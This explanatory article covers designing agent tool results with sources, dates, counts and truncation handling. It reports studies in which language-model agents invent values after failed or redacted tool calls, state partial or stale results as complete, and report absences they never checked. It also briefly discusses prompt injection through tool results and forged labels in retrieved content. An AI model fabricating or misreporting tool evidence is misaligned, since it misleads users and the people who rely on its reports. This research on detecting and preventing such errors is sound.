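# Designing tool outputs with sources and timestamps to reduce unsupported claims by language-model agents

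## How a tool result leads to an unsupported claim

A language model on its own only generates text, so it cannot look up today's weather, a company's stock levels or a patient's latest blood test. A language-model agent gets this information through tools, which are functions such as a web search or a database query that a surrounding program runs at the model's request. The plain text or structured data that a tool returns is the tool result. It is usually the agent's only evidence about anything private or newer than the model's training data.

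An unsupported claim is a statement that the agent's evidence does not establish, whether or not the statement is true. If a database query fails and the agent reports 40 units in stock anyway, the claim is unsupported even if there are 40 units. Some unsupported claims come from the model alone, but others arise because a tool result omits where a record came from, how old it is, or how much of the database the search covered.

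### One call, from request to answer

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a documentation page for developers who build on Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for the current weather in San Francisco. The model requests a call to a weather tool, specifying the place and the unit (celsius). The developer's application runs the lookup and returns a result that contains only "15 degrees". The model then writes its answer.

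The tool result does not fully support the answer "It is 15 °C in San Francisco right now," though that answer is probably right. The model can get the place and the temperature scale from the request earlier in the conversation, but nothing there gives the time of the reading or the weather station, or shows whether the number is a measurement or a forecast. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model receives the tool's schema (a description of the tool and its inputs) and the result but never the code, so it can't check how the number was produced. These gaps matter little for weather, but tools also return account balances and laboratory values in the same format.

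An unsupported claim can start with an error in the agent's request to a tool. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent for factory data whose twelve tools accepted any text as an identifier. When a user asked for non-conformance trends (records of defective work) at the bonding station, the model made up a plausible identifier, the query matched zero rows, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a controlled experiment on the same problem, the model invented 43% of the identifier values across 72 calls. The query ran correctly, but zero rows can mean either that a station has no defects or that it does not exist. A tool that checked the identifier first could have returned a different message for each case.

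A tool call can succeed technically and still return something useless. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, lists among the failures seen in production a successful call that returns a cached snapshot of a system that has since changed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do with unusable results by forcing a model to call a tool, then returning a payload that could not answer the question, with a status field that read either "error" or "ok". Under a deployment-style system prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, never misled the user when the status was "error". When the status was "ok" and a redaction mark replaced the value, 45.3% of responses either presented a value anyway or made up a reason for withholding it.

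The status word may not explain the whole difference, since the payloads also differed in content. Among the results marked "ok", the rate was only 3.5% for those that visibly broke off before the value. A visible cutoff seems to do less harm than a placeholder in place of the answer.

The tool's internal result also has to be converted to text, by code that Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, calls the formatter. A weather service may well return a station name and an observation time along with the temperature, but a formatter that prints only "15 degrees" omits both. A formatter can also make an estimate look exact. Jeffries studied a research assistant for a historical archive, in which one tool found a search term in a transcript and estimated the page from the term's position. A match halfway through a 14-page document, for example, was assigned to page 8. An early draft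 of the formatter printed these page numbers without marking them as estimates, which code review caught before release.

The last layer before the model is the harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) uses the word for the program around the model that runs the tools, stores the conversation and builds each prompt. A harness may shorten a long result, blank old results to make room, or replace an empty one with a sentence such as "(completed with no output)", so that the model does not mistake an empty result for a failure. These sentences are reliable only if the harness's own records are correct. One mode of Joshi's harness reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command was still running and later finished. An agent that told the user the command had stopped would have been wrong, even though the harness's report was the best evidence it had.

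A harness can fail to call a tool that the model requested. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) traces a large share of fabricated answers to a parser that gave priority to a final answer over a tool request. When a model wrote both in the same output, the harness ended the run without calling the tool, and the answer contained whatever result the model had predicted. This happened in 462 of the 469 faulty runs of proprietary models with no tool call.

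*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) points out that a run log records what reached the model, not what the tool produced. Searching the log therefore will not reveal what was lost between the two.

### Origin, age and extent

A few pieces of information limit what an agent may conclude from a tool result. The examples in this table all use one invented record, a company's hotel allowance for business trips, which an agent looks up on 5 December 2026.

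| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Information on where a value came from: the system, the record, the author and any calculation | "Finance handbook, page 12, by the travel office" |
| Source date | When someone wrote the underlying record or last changed it | "Last edited 3 March 2024" |
| Retrieval date | When the tool fetched the record | "Fetched 5 December 2026" |
| Validity boundary | An explicit statement of when a piece of evidence stops applying | "Covers trips that start before 1 January 2026" |
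| Freshness | How well a result still describes the world at the time of use | Poor: the 2024 allowance no longer covers a trip in December 2026 |
| Bounded result | A result of a set size that also states what it leaves out | "Showing 5 of 38 travel rules; 33 not shown" |

Source date and retrieval date are easy to confuse, and some papers call the retrieval date the collection date. If a tool prints only the retrieval date, "5 December 2026", beside the allowance, a 2024 rule looks new. A tool can't simply read freshness off a record as it can the two dates, because freshness depends on how fast that kind of fact changes. A ten-year-old boiling point is still fresh, but a two-hour-old share price may not be. For bounded results, Joshi also asks that the full output stay retrievable, for instance in a file the agent can open.

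Even an accurate source date does not show whether the source still applies. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) illustrates this with an example from American law. For four decades, the *Chevron* decision required courts to defer to federal agencies, until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. A 2015 legal memo explaining *Chevron* is good evidence for a question about the law in 2020 but bad evidence for a question about 2025, and the memo's date does not reveal the difference. Ahmed and colleagues call the missing property temporal applicability, meaning whether the evidence still applies at the time the question is about, and a validity boundary states it explicitly.

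The concern with provenance comes from databases. Buneman, Khanna and Tan warned in *Data Provenance* (2001) that copying and transforming data typically destroys the record of its origin. The web standards body W3C widened the idea in *PROV-Overview* (2013) to cover the people and activities behind any piece of data. The question of origin then arose for text generated by language models that cite passages, and *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formally defined what makes text attributable to identified sources.

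### Four ways to claim too much

An agent can invent a value that the tool never returned. In an example from Sethi and colleagues, a user asks for an account balance, the tool returns "#Zx!!" with the status "ok", and the agent replies that the balance is $4,182.30. The reply looks grounded because a tool did run. The same was true when a conference assistant built at Sentry (*Reading the agent traces is how you make the call*, 2026) named speakers although its tool returned only session tracks. Across the eight kinds of tool failure that Sethi and colleagues tested, 14.1% of responses under the deployment-style prompt misled the user, almost always by presenting a value.

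Miscopying is a different fault, in which the tool returns a usable value and the answer contradicts it. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of faulty answers to tool results, labels contradictions separately from unsupported additions. In one example, the tool returns 17 "buy" and 3 "hold" ratings for Apple shares, and the answer gives 30 and 10. Ivanov and colleagues made this example by changing the tool's data after the answer was written, so it illustrates the category but isn't evidence of how often models make this error. The distinction matters for detection because a program can catch a contradiction by comparing 17 with 30, but to catch an invented value it has to notice that the field is missing from the result.

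An agent states a partial result as complete when it leaves out the limit on a search or never sees it. The archive assistant's tool, for example, printed "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched. The same failure produces false absences, in which the agent searches part of a record, finds nothing, and writes "no match" instead of "no match in the part searched". *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) lists false absences, misstated counts, and inferences presented as verified facts among the errors that a checking system for agents should catch.

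Finally, an agent can state an old value as current or an estimate as certain. It might report a stock level from last night's cache as what is on the shelf now. It might also present the archive tool's guess at a page number as fact, and a historian might then put it in a footnote.

Better tool results can help with some of these errors more than others. A model that changes 17 to 30 already had the correct number in its prompt, and there is no reason to expect a timestamp to make it copy more accurately. When a result is partial, old or estimated, the agent may be repeating the text accurately, and the formatter could have included the missing qualification. Invention probably falls in between. It almost disappeared in the tests by Sethi and colleagues when the result explicitly reported an error, but the tool or the harness must detect the failure before it can be reported.

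### Supported and correct

Whether a claim is supported depends on the evidence the agent has seen, not on whether the claim is correct. Support and correctness usually coincide, so it is easy to measure one and mistake it for the other.

An unsupported claim can be true by luck. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) presents a test that can count such claims. The model receives a table of five candidates and must name the one that qualifies or answer that the evidence does not establish one. One field reads NOT_SUPPLIED, which the instructions define as unknown, not false, and a single tool call would fetch the value. A separate program, which doesn't need the hidden value, tries every permitted value in the empty field. If different values lead to different right answers, a model that names a candidate without fetching the value has made an unsupported claim.

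Qwen3-32B made such claims in 33 of 512 first responses. Gemma 4 called the tool every time and made none. In a separate experiment with 64 cases that needed the missing evidence, 21 answers were unsupported: 10 were wrong and 11 were right by accident. A benchmark that scored only accuracy would have counted those 11 as successes. The puzzles are artificial and each model ran in one fixed local setup, so the rates don't carry over to deployed agents, but the method of counting unsupported answers separately from wrong ones does.

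A claim can also lose its support even if the facts haven't changed. In another example from Ivanov and colleagues, a colour-conversion tool returns red, green and blue values of 184, 147 and 115, and the researchers delete the red and blue values from the result. If an answer still gives all three values, the edited result supports only the green one.

A false claim is harder to catch when the visible text supports it. One tool in the archive that Jeffries studied searched only the first 1,000,000 characters of each text field, but printed "Searched the FULL text" when it found nothing. In one transcript of 1,031,201 characters, the search term first appeared at position 1,000,072. An agent that reported the term absent from that transcript would have been repeating the tool's output. A verifier, meaning a program or second model that checks an agent's claims against evidence, can't catch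 the error if its only evidence is the same text. Jeffries gave verifiers a set of false answers from this system. They rejected all of them only when they were given the missing facts and asked to judge whether each answer was correct, rather than whether it was supported.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove a small theorem that helps explain why a more capable model does not by itself close this gap. The theorem considers a question that has an answer in one possible state of the world and none in another, and a model that receives the same input in both. To be honest, the model must give the answer with probability at least 1 − ε in the first state and decline with probability at least 1 − ε in the second, where ε is a small allowance for error. Because the input is the same, the model's output probabilities are also the same in both states.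 It therefore cannot meet both requirements when ε is below one half, since the two probabilities would add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1.

The theorem concerns a model that sees only the question, but its arithmetic requires only identical input, so it also applies to a tool result that reads the same whether or not the search was complete. An agent can sometimes detect an incomplete search by making another call or noticing a suspiciously round count. Otherwise, the tool's text has to differ between the two cases, which it can do by including a date, a total or a stated search limit. Mason and Anand propose something similar, that a system should tie each assertion to a source that others can check, including which tool supplied the information and when.

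## What a tool result can say about its source, date and limits

In an invented example, an employee of a large company asks an agent on 5 December 2026 who in the company has worked on electric-vehicle battery recycling. The agent calls a people-finding tool, which matches 63 profiles in the staff directory and returns this text:

```
Found 5 people:
1. Tomas Abebe (1187), London, 4 years' experience
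2. Ruth Adler (2208), Process Engineer, Leeds, 9 years' experience
3. Ivo Bartos (3915), Chemist, Prague, 6 years' experience
4. Lena Berg (5032), Policy Analyst, Oslo, 3 years' experience
5. Dana Birch (4471), Head of Recycling, London, 12 years' experience
```

The agent can't learn from this text that 58 more people matched, that the order is alphabetical, or that nobody has edited Birch's job title for 14 months. The tool's developer could add all of this, but common standards do little to encourage it.

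The Model Context Protocol is a standard in which a server program offers tools and a client in the agent's application calls them. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), from the current July 2026 version, allows a result to contain text, structured data (named fields that a program can read) or both. The developer chooses the fields and may publish an output schema, which lists them and their types. The server's structured results must then match that schema. The protocol's sample schema for a weather tool requires temperature, conditions and humidity, but has no field for a date or a source.

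### Coverage and counts

A search tool may change a query before running it, so the result should include the query as executed. Suppose the people-finding tool drops "electric-vehicle" because no profile contains the term. The five people it returns may then have worked only on phone batteries. A web search tool documented on Docs.rs, a site for Rust software libraries, returns the original query with its results, but that would not reveal a dropped word.

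The agent also needs information about what the tool searched. In the example, the tool searched the profiles of 2,140 employees, but no contractor profiles or project files. Anthropic's *Define tools* recommends putting important limitations in the tool's description, which the model receives before it calls the tool. This works well for limits that never change, because the tool need not repeat them in every result. A limit that rarely applies is better stated in the results it affects. In the archive that Jeffries studied, only 14 of 17,807 documents had a transcript longer than the search tool's character limit, so a warning in the description would have been irrelevant to nearly every search.

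A count needs to give both the number of matches found and the number shown. The Tertiary Education Commission's *Pagination*, a page for developers who use the New Zealand agency's data, has a sample response with 807 records in total and 20 returned. The Model Context Protocol has no standard field for either number. Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) covers lists of the tools, prompts and resources (files or other data) that a server offers, not the results of tool calls. For those lists, the server sends a cursor, a piece of text that the client hands back to get the next page, but no total. A client that ignores the cursor gets the first page and no error, according to a guide to the protocol's Python software, also titled *Pagination*.

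Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) introduces a required field, `resultType`, with the value "complete" for every ordinary result. This value means only that the server needs no more input to finish the call, but a model that reads the raw result could take it to mean that a search was exhaustive.

Some tools have good reasons to omit a total. Counting every match can be slow in a large database, and one of the archive's formatters received only the fetched records, so it had no total to print. Such a tool can fetch one more record than it shows. If it shows five people and finds a sixth, it can accurately report "5 shown, more exist" without counting every match.

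To fetch the rest, the agent needs a cursor in the text it reads and a tool that accepts that cursor. At five people per page, retrieving all 63 would take 13 calls, and some people may be repeated or missed if the staff directory changes between calls. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) warns that clients may see such duplicates or gaps when the data changes between pages of a list.

### Identifiers and sources

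The number 4471 beside Birch's name could be a staff number, a badge number or a telephone extension. Jeffries's archive numbered documents and page scans separately, and all but two document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. An agent that passed a document number to the scan tool therefore got a successful response and the wrong scan. A label such as "staff:4471" identifies the numbering system, but labels of this kind barely reduced the error in Jeffries's experiment. Jeffries concludes that code has to enforce the distinction, for instance by rejecting an identifier of the wrong type.

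Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends readable names over UUIDs (long strings of random-looking characters). Anthropic found that this change alone reduced Claude's hallucinations in retrieval tasks. *Define tools*, however, lists UUIDs among the identifiers that a tool should return. A tool can do both by returning the name and the identifier together. The agent can then use the name "Dana Birch" in its answer to the user and the identifier in its next call, since two employees may share that name.

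Developer tools have better support for recording a source than for most of these other fields. Anthropic's *Search results* describes a format that requires every result to have a title and a source, which is either a web address or an internal identifier. Claude's citations repeat the title and source. A Model Context Protocol tool can return a link to the underlying record.

A link identifies the record but not who is responsible for its contents. W3C's provenance standard, PROV, distinguishes an entity (here the profile) from the activity that produced it and the agent responsible, which can be a person, organisation or software. In the example, the personnel department enters job titles, but employees write their own lists of skills. The claim that Birch has worked on battery recycling therefore rests on Birch's own word, even though it appears in the same profile as the job title.

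### Dates

Database designers distinguish valid time, the period during which a fact is true, from recording time, when the database stored it. Suppose Birch became Head of Recycling in July 2025 and the personnel department entered the title on 2 October. The valid time starts in July and the recording time is 2 October. If Birch changed jobs in March 2026 and nobody updated the directory, the entry would still show the old title and the October date. A source date is a recording time, so on its own it supports a claim about what the directory contained but not about Birch's current job.

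Source dates can also make a value look newer than it is. If a tool reports only when someone last edited any part of a profile, a corrected telephone number makes an old job title look recent. Some old entries are still correct, since people often keep a job for years. If the directory stores the date someone last confirmed the title, that would be more useful than the date of the last edit.

Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) defines an optional annotation, `lastModified`, for the time when a resource last changed, and tool results may use it too. The client can display the date or sort by it, but the specification does not require the client to pass it on to the model. Anthropic's search-result format has no date field, so a developer would have to write the date into the title or the text. Anthropic's web search tool does return a source date. In a sample response, the `page_age`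 field is "April 30, 2025" for a Wikipedia article about the mathematician Claude Shannon. The page's age hardly matters in that example because the question is when Shannon was born, but it would matter if the question were about someone's current job title.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a timestamp called `retrieved_at` that gives the retrieval date. The tool may return a stored copy of a page instead of the latest version, and the documentation does not specify whether the timestamp then refers to the original download or the agent's request. A tool that stores copies should give the time of the original download, because a copy downloaded on Monday but timestamped Friday would look four days newer than it is.

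The protocol's nearest equivalent to a validity boundary is `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds after a response arrives for which a client may treat it as fresh. Servers must supply it for lists and for resources that a client reads, but need not supply it for tool calls. It limits only the age of the client's copy, however old the facts in that copy are. A server could send Birch's profile with a limit of five minutes, and the client would treat a 14-month-old title as fresh for those five minutes.

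Some facts have a known end. If Lena Berg is on loan to the Oslo office until 31 January 2027, the tool can print that date, and the agent has no grounds for saying Berg is in Oslo in March. *Tools* gives the example of a shopping basket that expires after 24 hours without activity, and recommends stating the limit in the description of the tool that creates the basket. Most records have no known end, though, and inventing one would add an unsupported claim.

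### Estimates and missing values

The tool estimated Birch's 12 years of experience from the earliest job in the profile, which might have been in another field. Jeffries recommends marking every derived value as estimated or confirmed, but those labels do not cover exact calculations such as the total of 63 matches. Naming the method, as in "estimated from the earliest job in the profile", lets the agent or user judge what could be wrong with the number. Labeling every calculation, including simple sums, would make the few labels that matter hard to notice.

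A missing value is harder to interpret. Abebe's job title is missing from the bare result, which could mean that Abebe has no title, the tool did not look for one, the user's account is not allowed to read it, or the lookup failed. tianpan.co (2026), a software blog, recommends a convention in which an absent field does not apply, a field with the value null applies but is unknown, and any other field holds a value. This takes little work, but null still covers the last three cases, and a short reason beside it would distinguish them.

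The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from returning an empty list for a resource that does not exist, because the client might treat the resource as existing but empty. The rule does not cover tool results, for which the protocol provides one error flag and leaves the explanation to the developer. Anthropic's web fetch tool has separate error codes for addresses blocked by rules, pages that fail to load and too many requests. When a search fails or finds nothing, Anthropic recommends returning a short text that describes the outcome, but its only sample text, "No results found.", would be wrong if the search had failed.

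Of the reasons a tool might find nothing, "not searched" is probably the one developers forget most often. Jeffries found that a tool in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent system, searched only recent messages and reported older ones as not found.

The exact reason for a missing result can reveal private information. If a tool returns "not permitted" for employees with a disciplinary record and "none exists" for everyone else, the user can work out who has one. For such fields, the tool should return the same message for every employee, such as "not available to this account", even though this gives the agent less information.

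### The example in full

Here is the same search with these fields filled in:

```
STAFF SEARCH
Query run: skills contain "battery recycling" ("electric-vehicle" dropped: no profile uses it)
Searched: profiles of 2,140 current employees. Not searched: contractors, project files
Matches: 63 found, 5 shown, 58 not shown. Order: surname, not relevance
Next page: call find_people with cursor "p2"
Source: staff directory, fetched 2026-12-05 09:12 UTC
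Skills: written by the employee. Job title and office: entered by personnel
Experience: estimated from the earliest job in the profile

1. Tomas Abebe [staff:1187]. Job title: not permitted for this account. London. About 4 years
2. Ruth Adler [staff:2208]. Process Engineer (edited 2026-09-14). Leeds. About 9 years
3. Ivo Bartos [staff:3915]. Chemist (edited 2026-11-03). Prague. About 6 years
4. Lena Berg [staff:5032]. Policy Analyst (edited 2026-08-20). Oslo until 2027-01-31. About 3 years
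5. Dana Birch [staff:4471]. Head of Recycling (edited 2025-10-02). London. About 12 years
```

The table compares what an agent may claim from each version.

| Claim | Bare result | Complete result |
|---|---|---|
| "Five employees match the search" | Seems to permit it, though it is false | Rules it out: 63 match |
| "These are our five leading experts" | Does not support it, but the short list suggests it | Does not support it: the order is alphabetical |
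| "Dana Birch is Head of Recycling" | Seems to permit it | Permits "the directory lists Birch as Head of Recycling, in an entry from October 2025" |
| "Dana Birch has 12 years' experience" | Seems to permit it | Permits "about 12 years, by an estimate" |
| "Tomas Abebe has no job title" | Does not support it, but the blank suggests it | Does not support it: the account may not read the title |
| "Lena Berg will be in Oslo in March 2027" | Does not support it | Does not support it: the entry covers Oslo only until 31 January |
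| "No contractor has this skill" | Does not support it | Does not support it: the tool did not search contractors |
| "63 of 2,140 employees list battery recycling as a skill" | Does not support it | Permits it |

The extra fields make the agent more cautious and, as the last row shows, also let it give the user a better answer.

### Choosing the form of the labels

The complete version puts some labels at the top and others beside single values. A single label for the whole result is shorter and works for a source or date that all the values share, such as the retrieval time here. Job titles need separate labels because their edit dates range from October 2025 to November 2026. The protocol's `lastModified` annotation applies to a whole block of content, so a tool that returns five people in one block can use it to give only one date for all five. The tool could return a separate block for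 each person, but each profile would still mix values of different ages. Even the complete version gives no edit date for anyone's office.

An agent can also miss that a label applies to more than one value. The repaired text in Jeffries's experiment reads "ESTIMATED page 8 of 14, archive page 149". Both page numbers come from the same guess, but agents sometimes treated 149 as certain. This is a reason to label each uncertain value separately, at least when a reader might quote it alone.

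A tool can give both the date of a document's last edit and its age at the time of the search, as in "edited 2025-10-02, 14 months before this search", which stays correct however late someone reads it. Including the age saves the model from calculating it and helps when the prompt doesn't include today's date. "Edited 14 months ago" would become false if it stayed in a long conversation or if the agent copied it into notes that another agent read months later. Writing the date in year-month-day order avoids confusion between European and American formats.

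Structured data makes it easier for a program to check for missing labels. A developer can list `matches_found` and `matches_shown` as required fields in the output schema, and the client can reject a result without them. A later checking program can also read the number 63 directly instead of searching a sentence for it. But a schema checks only the form of a value, so a result that wrongly gives 5 for `matches_found` still passes. Field names can also mislead, since `total` might mean the total found or the total returned.

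Prose can explain what a field name cannot, such as why the tool dropped a word from the query. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a tool returning structured data also return the same data as text, for older clients. The two versions sometimes differ even in the protocol's own examples. In a sample list of users, the text includes "Found 2 users", but the structured version has only the list. A developer who does not control the client should put every important label in both versions. Anthropic found that neither JSON, XML nor Markdown works best everywhere, and recommends testing them on the task at hand.

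Some tool results also include instructions for the agent. Jeffries's repaired text states that the tool searched only part of a document, then adds "do NOT tell the user it is absent". The instruction may help a model that would not draw that conclusion on its own, but Jeffries's experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from it, because the repaired texts combined facts with instructions. Instructions can also be wrong. The faulty version told the agent that it could report the term as absent from the transcript, although the tool had not searched all of it.

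Another objection is security, because attackers can hide commands in web pages and emails that reach a model through tool results. Anthropic therefore trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions in tool results. One Anthropic page, copied on Wombatech, advises developers to move instructions elsewhere and "Keep the tool result to just the data." Yet *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends adding helpful instructions when a tool cuts a result short. A reasonable compromise is to put facts in the result, including how to get the next page, and put rules for the model's behaviour in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. For example, the result could include "63 found, 5 shown" if the system prompt tells the model to "always report both counts".

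Including the source, date and limits makes a tool result longer. The complete version of the example has nearly three times as many words as the bare one. In Anthropic's guide, a detailed response from a tool for the messaging service Slack uses 206 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), and a concise one uses 72. The concise version returns only the messages, without the identifiers that the agent would need to fetch replies. Anthropic suggests letting the agent choose the format on each call.

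Labels add more tokens over a long task because the model rereads earlier results at each step. The total grows roughly as n(n+1)/2 for n steps, according to tianpan.co. If labels add 100 tokens to each of ten results, the model reads 100 extra tokens at the first step, 200 at the second and 5,500 in total. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, allows up to 25,000 tokens in a single tool result by default. On that scale, a few lines about coverage and dates add little, but a full history for every value would add a lot.

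Anthropic's guide recommends returning only "high signal" information and cutting technical details such as UUIDs and MIME types (codes for file types). It does not discuss source dates or retrieval dates. A developer who follows it could easily cut those too, since they look like technical details and most answers never quote them. It would be safer to keep counts, dates and reasons for missing values in both formats, and to save tokens by leaving out links and edit histories.

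A label can come from the tool's code or from the content the tool retrieves. The code can reliably report its own actions, such as the query it ran, the number of records it returned and the time. The content may include information the code lacks, such as a web page's publication date or a note that a newer policy has replaced this one, but whoever writes the content can also write a false label. For example, an employee could type "Verified by personnel, 5 December 2026" into a list of skills. If the tool prints that text among its own labels, the model cannot distinguish it from them. The tool should therefore keep such text in a separate field and attribute it, as in "profile text states: verified by personnel".

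Anthropic's security guidance also recommends stating what content is and where it came from, for example that a text is an email from an unknown sender. Labels written by tool code must still be taken on trust, since the Model Context Protocol does not check that a server's `lastModified` date is true, and the archive tool's own formatter wrote "Searched the FULL text". The model itself is a poor choice to write these labels because, as Mason and Anand argue, someone who sees only a model's text cannot reliably tell a grounded statement from a plausible invention. The same applies to a date or source that the model adds afterwards.

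## What is lost when results are long, cut or copied

The model never sees a date or count near the end of a tool result if the harness cuts the result before that point. Sehgal and colleagues measured how often the harness cut results in a working agent that diagnoses server faults from Linux kernel traces, which are detailed logs of what each process did. Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third, and every cut left broken JSON (the structured text format that most tools return). There was room for more text, since even the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once.

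### How a fixed-length cut deletes whole fields

The loss was very uneven. Among the cut results, one list of containers (isolated environments that run server programs) reached the model in 4.7% of 742 calls, while a second list in the same results reached it in 99.3%. An invented result with two short lists shows how this happens:

```
{"started":["backup","mailer"],"running":["web","search","billing"]}
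```

The code that produces this text always writes the fields in the same order. The harness then keeps a fixed number of characters from the start, whatever they contain. With a limit of 40 characters, the model receives this:

```
{"started":["backup","mailer"],"running"
```

In the cut result, the first list is complete, but only the name of the second remains. The closing brackets are also missing, so a program cannot parse the text. Because the fields are always in the same order, long results repeatedly lose the same late field, however important it is. The real harness had a limit of 6,000 characters.

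A row-aware cut removes whole rows from the lists instead of characters from the end. With the same 40-character limit, it could return this:

```
{"started":["backup"],"running":["web"]}
```

Both fields survive and the JSON is valid, but nothing in this text shows that three rows are missing, whereas the broken version is at least visibly damaged. A row-aware cut should therefore also report how many rows it dropped.

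Sehgal and colleagues stored each full result beside the text that reached the model, so they could test both kinds of cut on 864 recorded results. The fixed-length cut broke every result over the limit, and the row-aware cut broke none. The fixed-length cut broke half of the process listings but only 1% of the small summaries, so a developer who tests with short results could easily miss the problem. In one trace from a production system with 21 containers, the listing was 33,370 characters long. The fixed-length cut kept 30 of the 118 records in the first list and none of the 128 in the second, which held the evidence of the fault.

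Most logs don't allow this kind of replay. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of programming agents, tested limits of 30,000 and 100,000 bytes per tool result. Its logs kept only 2,000-character previews of the results, so no one can tell whether the lower limit ever shortened a result.

Sehgal and colleagues also read the truncation code in seven agent frameworks. Two cut by position, as their own harness did: langchain-core keeps the first 500 characters of a tool's output, and smolagents deletes the middle of anything over 20,000 characters. Three do not cut tool output at all, so long results fill the context window. One cuts only its own tracing data, and one has a component for shell commands that cuts by whole lines and reports that it did. The survey shows that the risk exists in more than one harness, but it does not show how often agents built on these frameworks lose something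 they need.

### Whether the cut changes the answer

The agent was less accurate on faults whose evidence was usually lost. It correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 faults that start a new process, which appear in the list that usually survived. It diagnosed only 0 to 24 of 60 faults in containers that were already running, which appear only in the list that usually vanished. But the second kind of fault may simply be harder to find in a kernel trace, as the researchers once believed. Comparing scores before and after the repair could not show which explanation is right, because the researchers had added two new analysis tools at the same time.

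They therefore ran a controlled experiment of 145 runs, putting the old defects back one at a time while keeping the model, tools and task the same. They wrote down their predictions first. The table gives the results for faults that start a new process. All figures except those for correct answers are medians per run.

| Version of the harness | Correct answers | Tool calls | Computations | Yield |
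|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, with a row-aware cut | 14 of 15 | 53 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Fixed-length cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 32 | 0.34 |
| Fixed-length cut, fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 36 | 0.31 |
| Fields in reverse order, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 16 | 0.61 |

Yield measures wasted work. It is the number of findings the agent records, relevant or not, divided by the number of computations it runs. A typical run recorded 11 findings in both cases, but it needed 18 computations with the repaired harness and 32 with the fixed-length cut.

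Sehgal and colleagues had predicted that reversing the fields would lower accuracy, because the list naming the faulty process would then come last and the cut would delete it. The cut deleted it from every listing, but the agent still named the process in all 15 runs. That process was the busiest in the trace, with 14.0% of all kernel events, so it appeared near the top of every sorted table the agent computed, and the cut leaves the top intact. They now think that a cut causes wrong answers only when the agent has no other way to get the evidence, and otherwise just creates extra work. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

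The best test so far of a fault that the agent has no second route to finding is a small replay of the production trace. The faulty service was one of five similar containers, each responsible for about 1.4% of kernel events. The agent named it in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 with the fixed-length cut. This is weak evidence, because if the cut made no difference, all three correct answers would still fall in the repaired group by chance about 12% of the time. Sehgal and colleagues leave open whether the cut caused the gap in accuracy. Their results also come from one harness, one model and one kind of task, with only five recordings of each type of fault.

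In the same harness, missing work could also look like evidence that there was nothing to find. The harness divided each investigation among several workers, which were supposed to pass their findings to the final stage, which wrote the diagnosis. In a separate set of 554 workers, about half stopped because they had reached their step limit, and 98 did not pass on any findings. The final stage could not distinguish a worker that had found nothing from one that had failed to report.

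### Output that the agent has to fetch

A harness can offer the output that doesn't fit on request, or save it to a file, instead of discarding it. This preserves the data, but the agent has to retrieve it.

Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, studied the logs of a program that connects programming agents to services such as code hosts and project trackers. Long results were common, and for one type of request to a project tracker, 37% of results exceeded 8,000 tokens. The program returned the first chunk of a long result and offered the rest on request, but the agents never asked for a second chunk. These logs come from a single deployment, and newer models may behave differently. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second matching record when a search reported two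 matches but showed only one.

If agents read only the first chunk, what goes into it matters a great deal. Petrova and colleagues tested whether the order within the chunk matters too. Five models had to pick the file relevant to a software problem from a list that contained it. A better ranking put the right file first in 70 to 72% of the lists instead of 50%, but the models found the file wherever it was in the list, and no model's accuracy changed by as much as 3 percentage points.

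*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) examines a different problem, which arises with files. In the study, agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a water-chemistry simulator whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. In the inline version, the tool returned the report itself, shortened if it was longer than 100,000 characters. In the stored version, the tool returned a table of contents, and the agent opened the lines it wanted.

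Storing the report lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 7.9, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy changed by less than a point for GPT-5.4 and two Claude models.

The loss came mainly from agents reading a different file. PHREEQC can write chosen quantities to a second file, with more digits than the report. For one question about the pH after a reaction, the report gave the correct option, 2.751. GPT-5.1 never opened the report. It read 2.75065 in the second file, which it had requested, truncated it instead of rounding, and chose 2.750. With stored reports, the three GPT models skipped the report in 42 to 60% of runs, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

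Because the simulator always gives the same output for the same input, Zhang and colleagues could rerun all 11,007 simulations and check whether each agent had computed the right value, seen it and used it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often whether the report was inline or in a file, but used it less often when the report was in a file. They also stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued from that point with each kind of delivery. It answered 71.2% of questions correctly with the report inline and 61.8% with the report in a file. This is stronger evidence than the kernel-trace study offers that delivery alone can change an answer.

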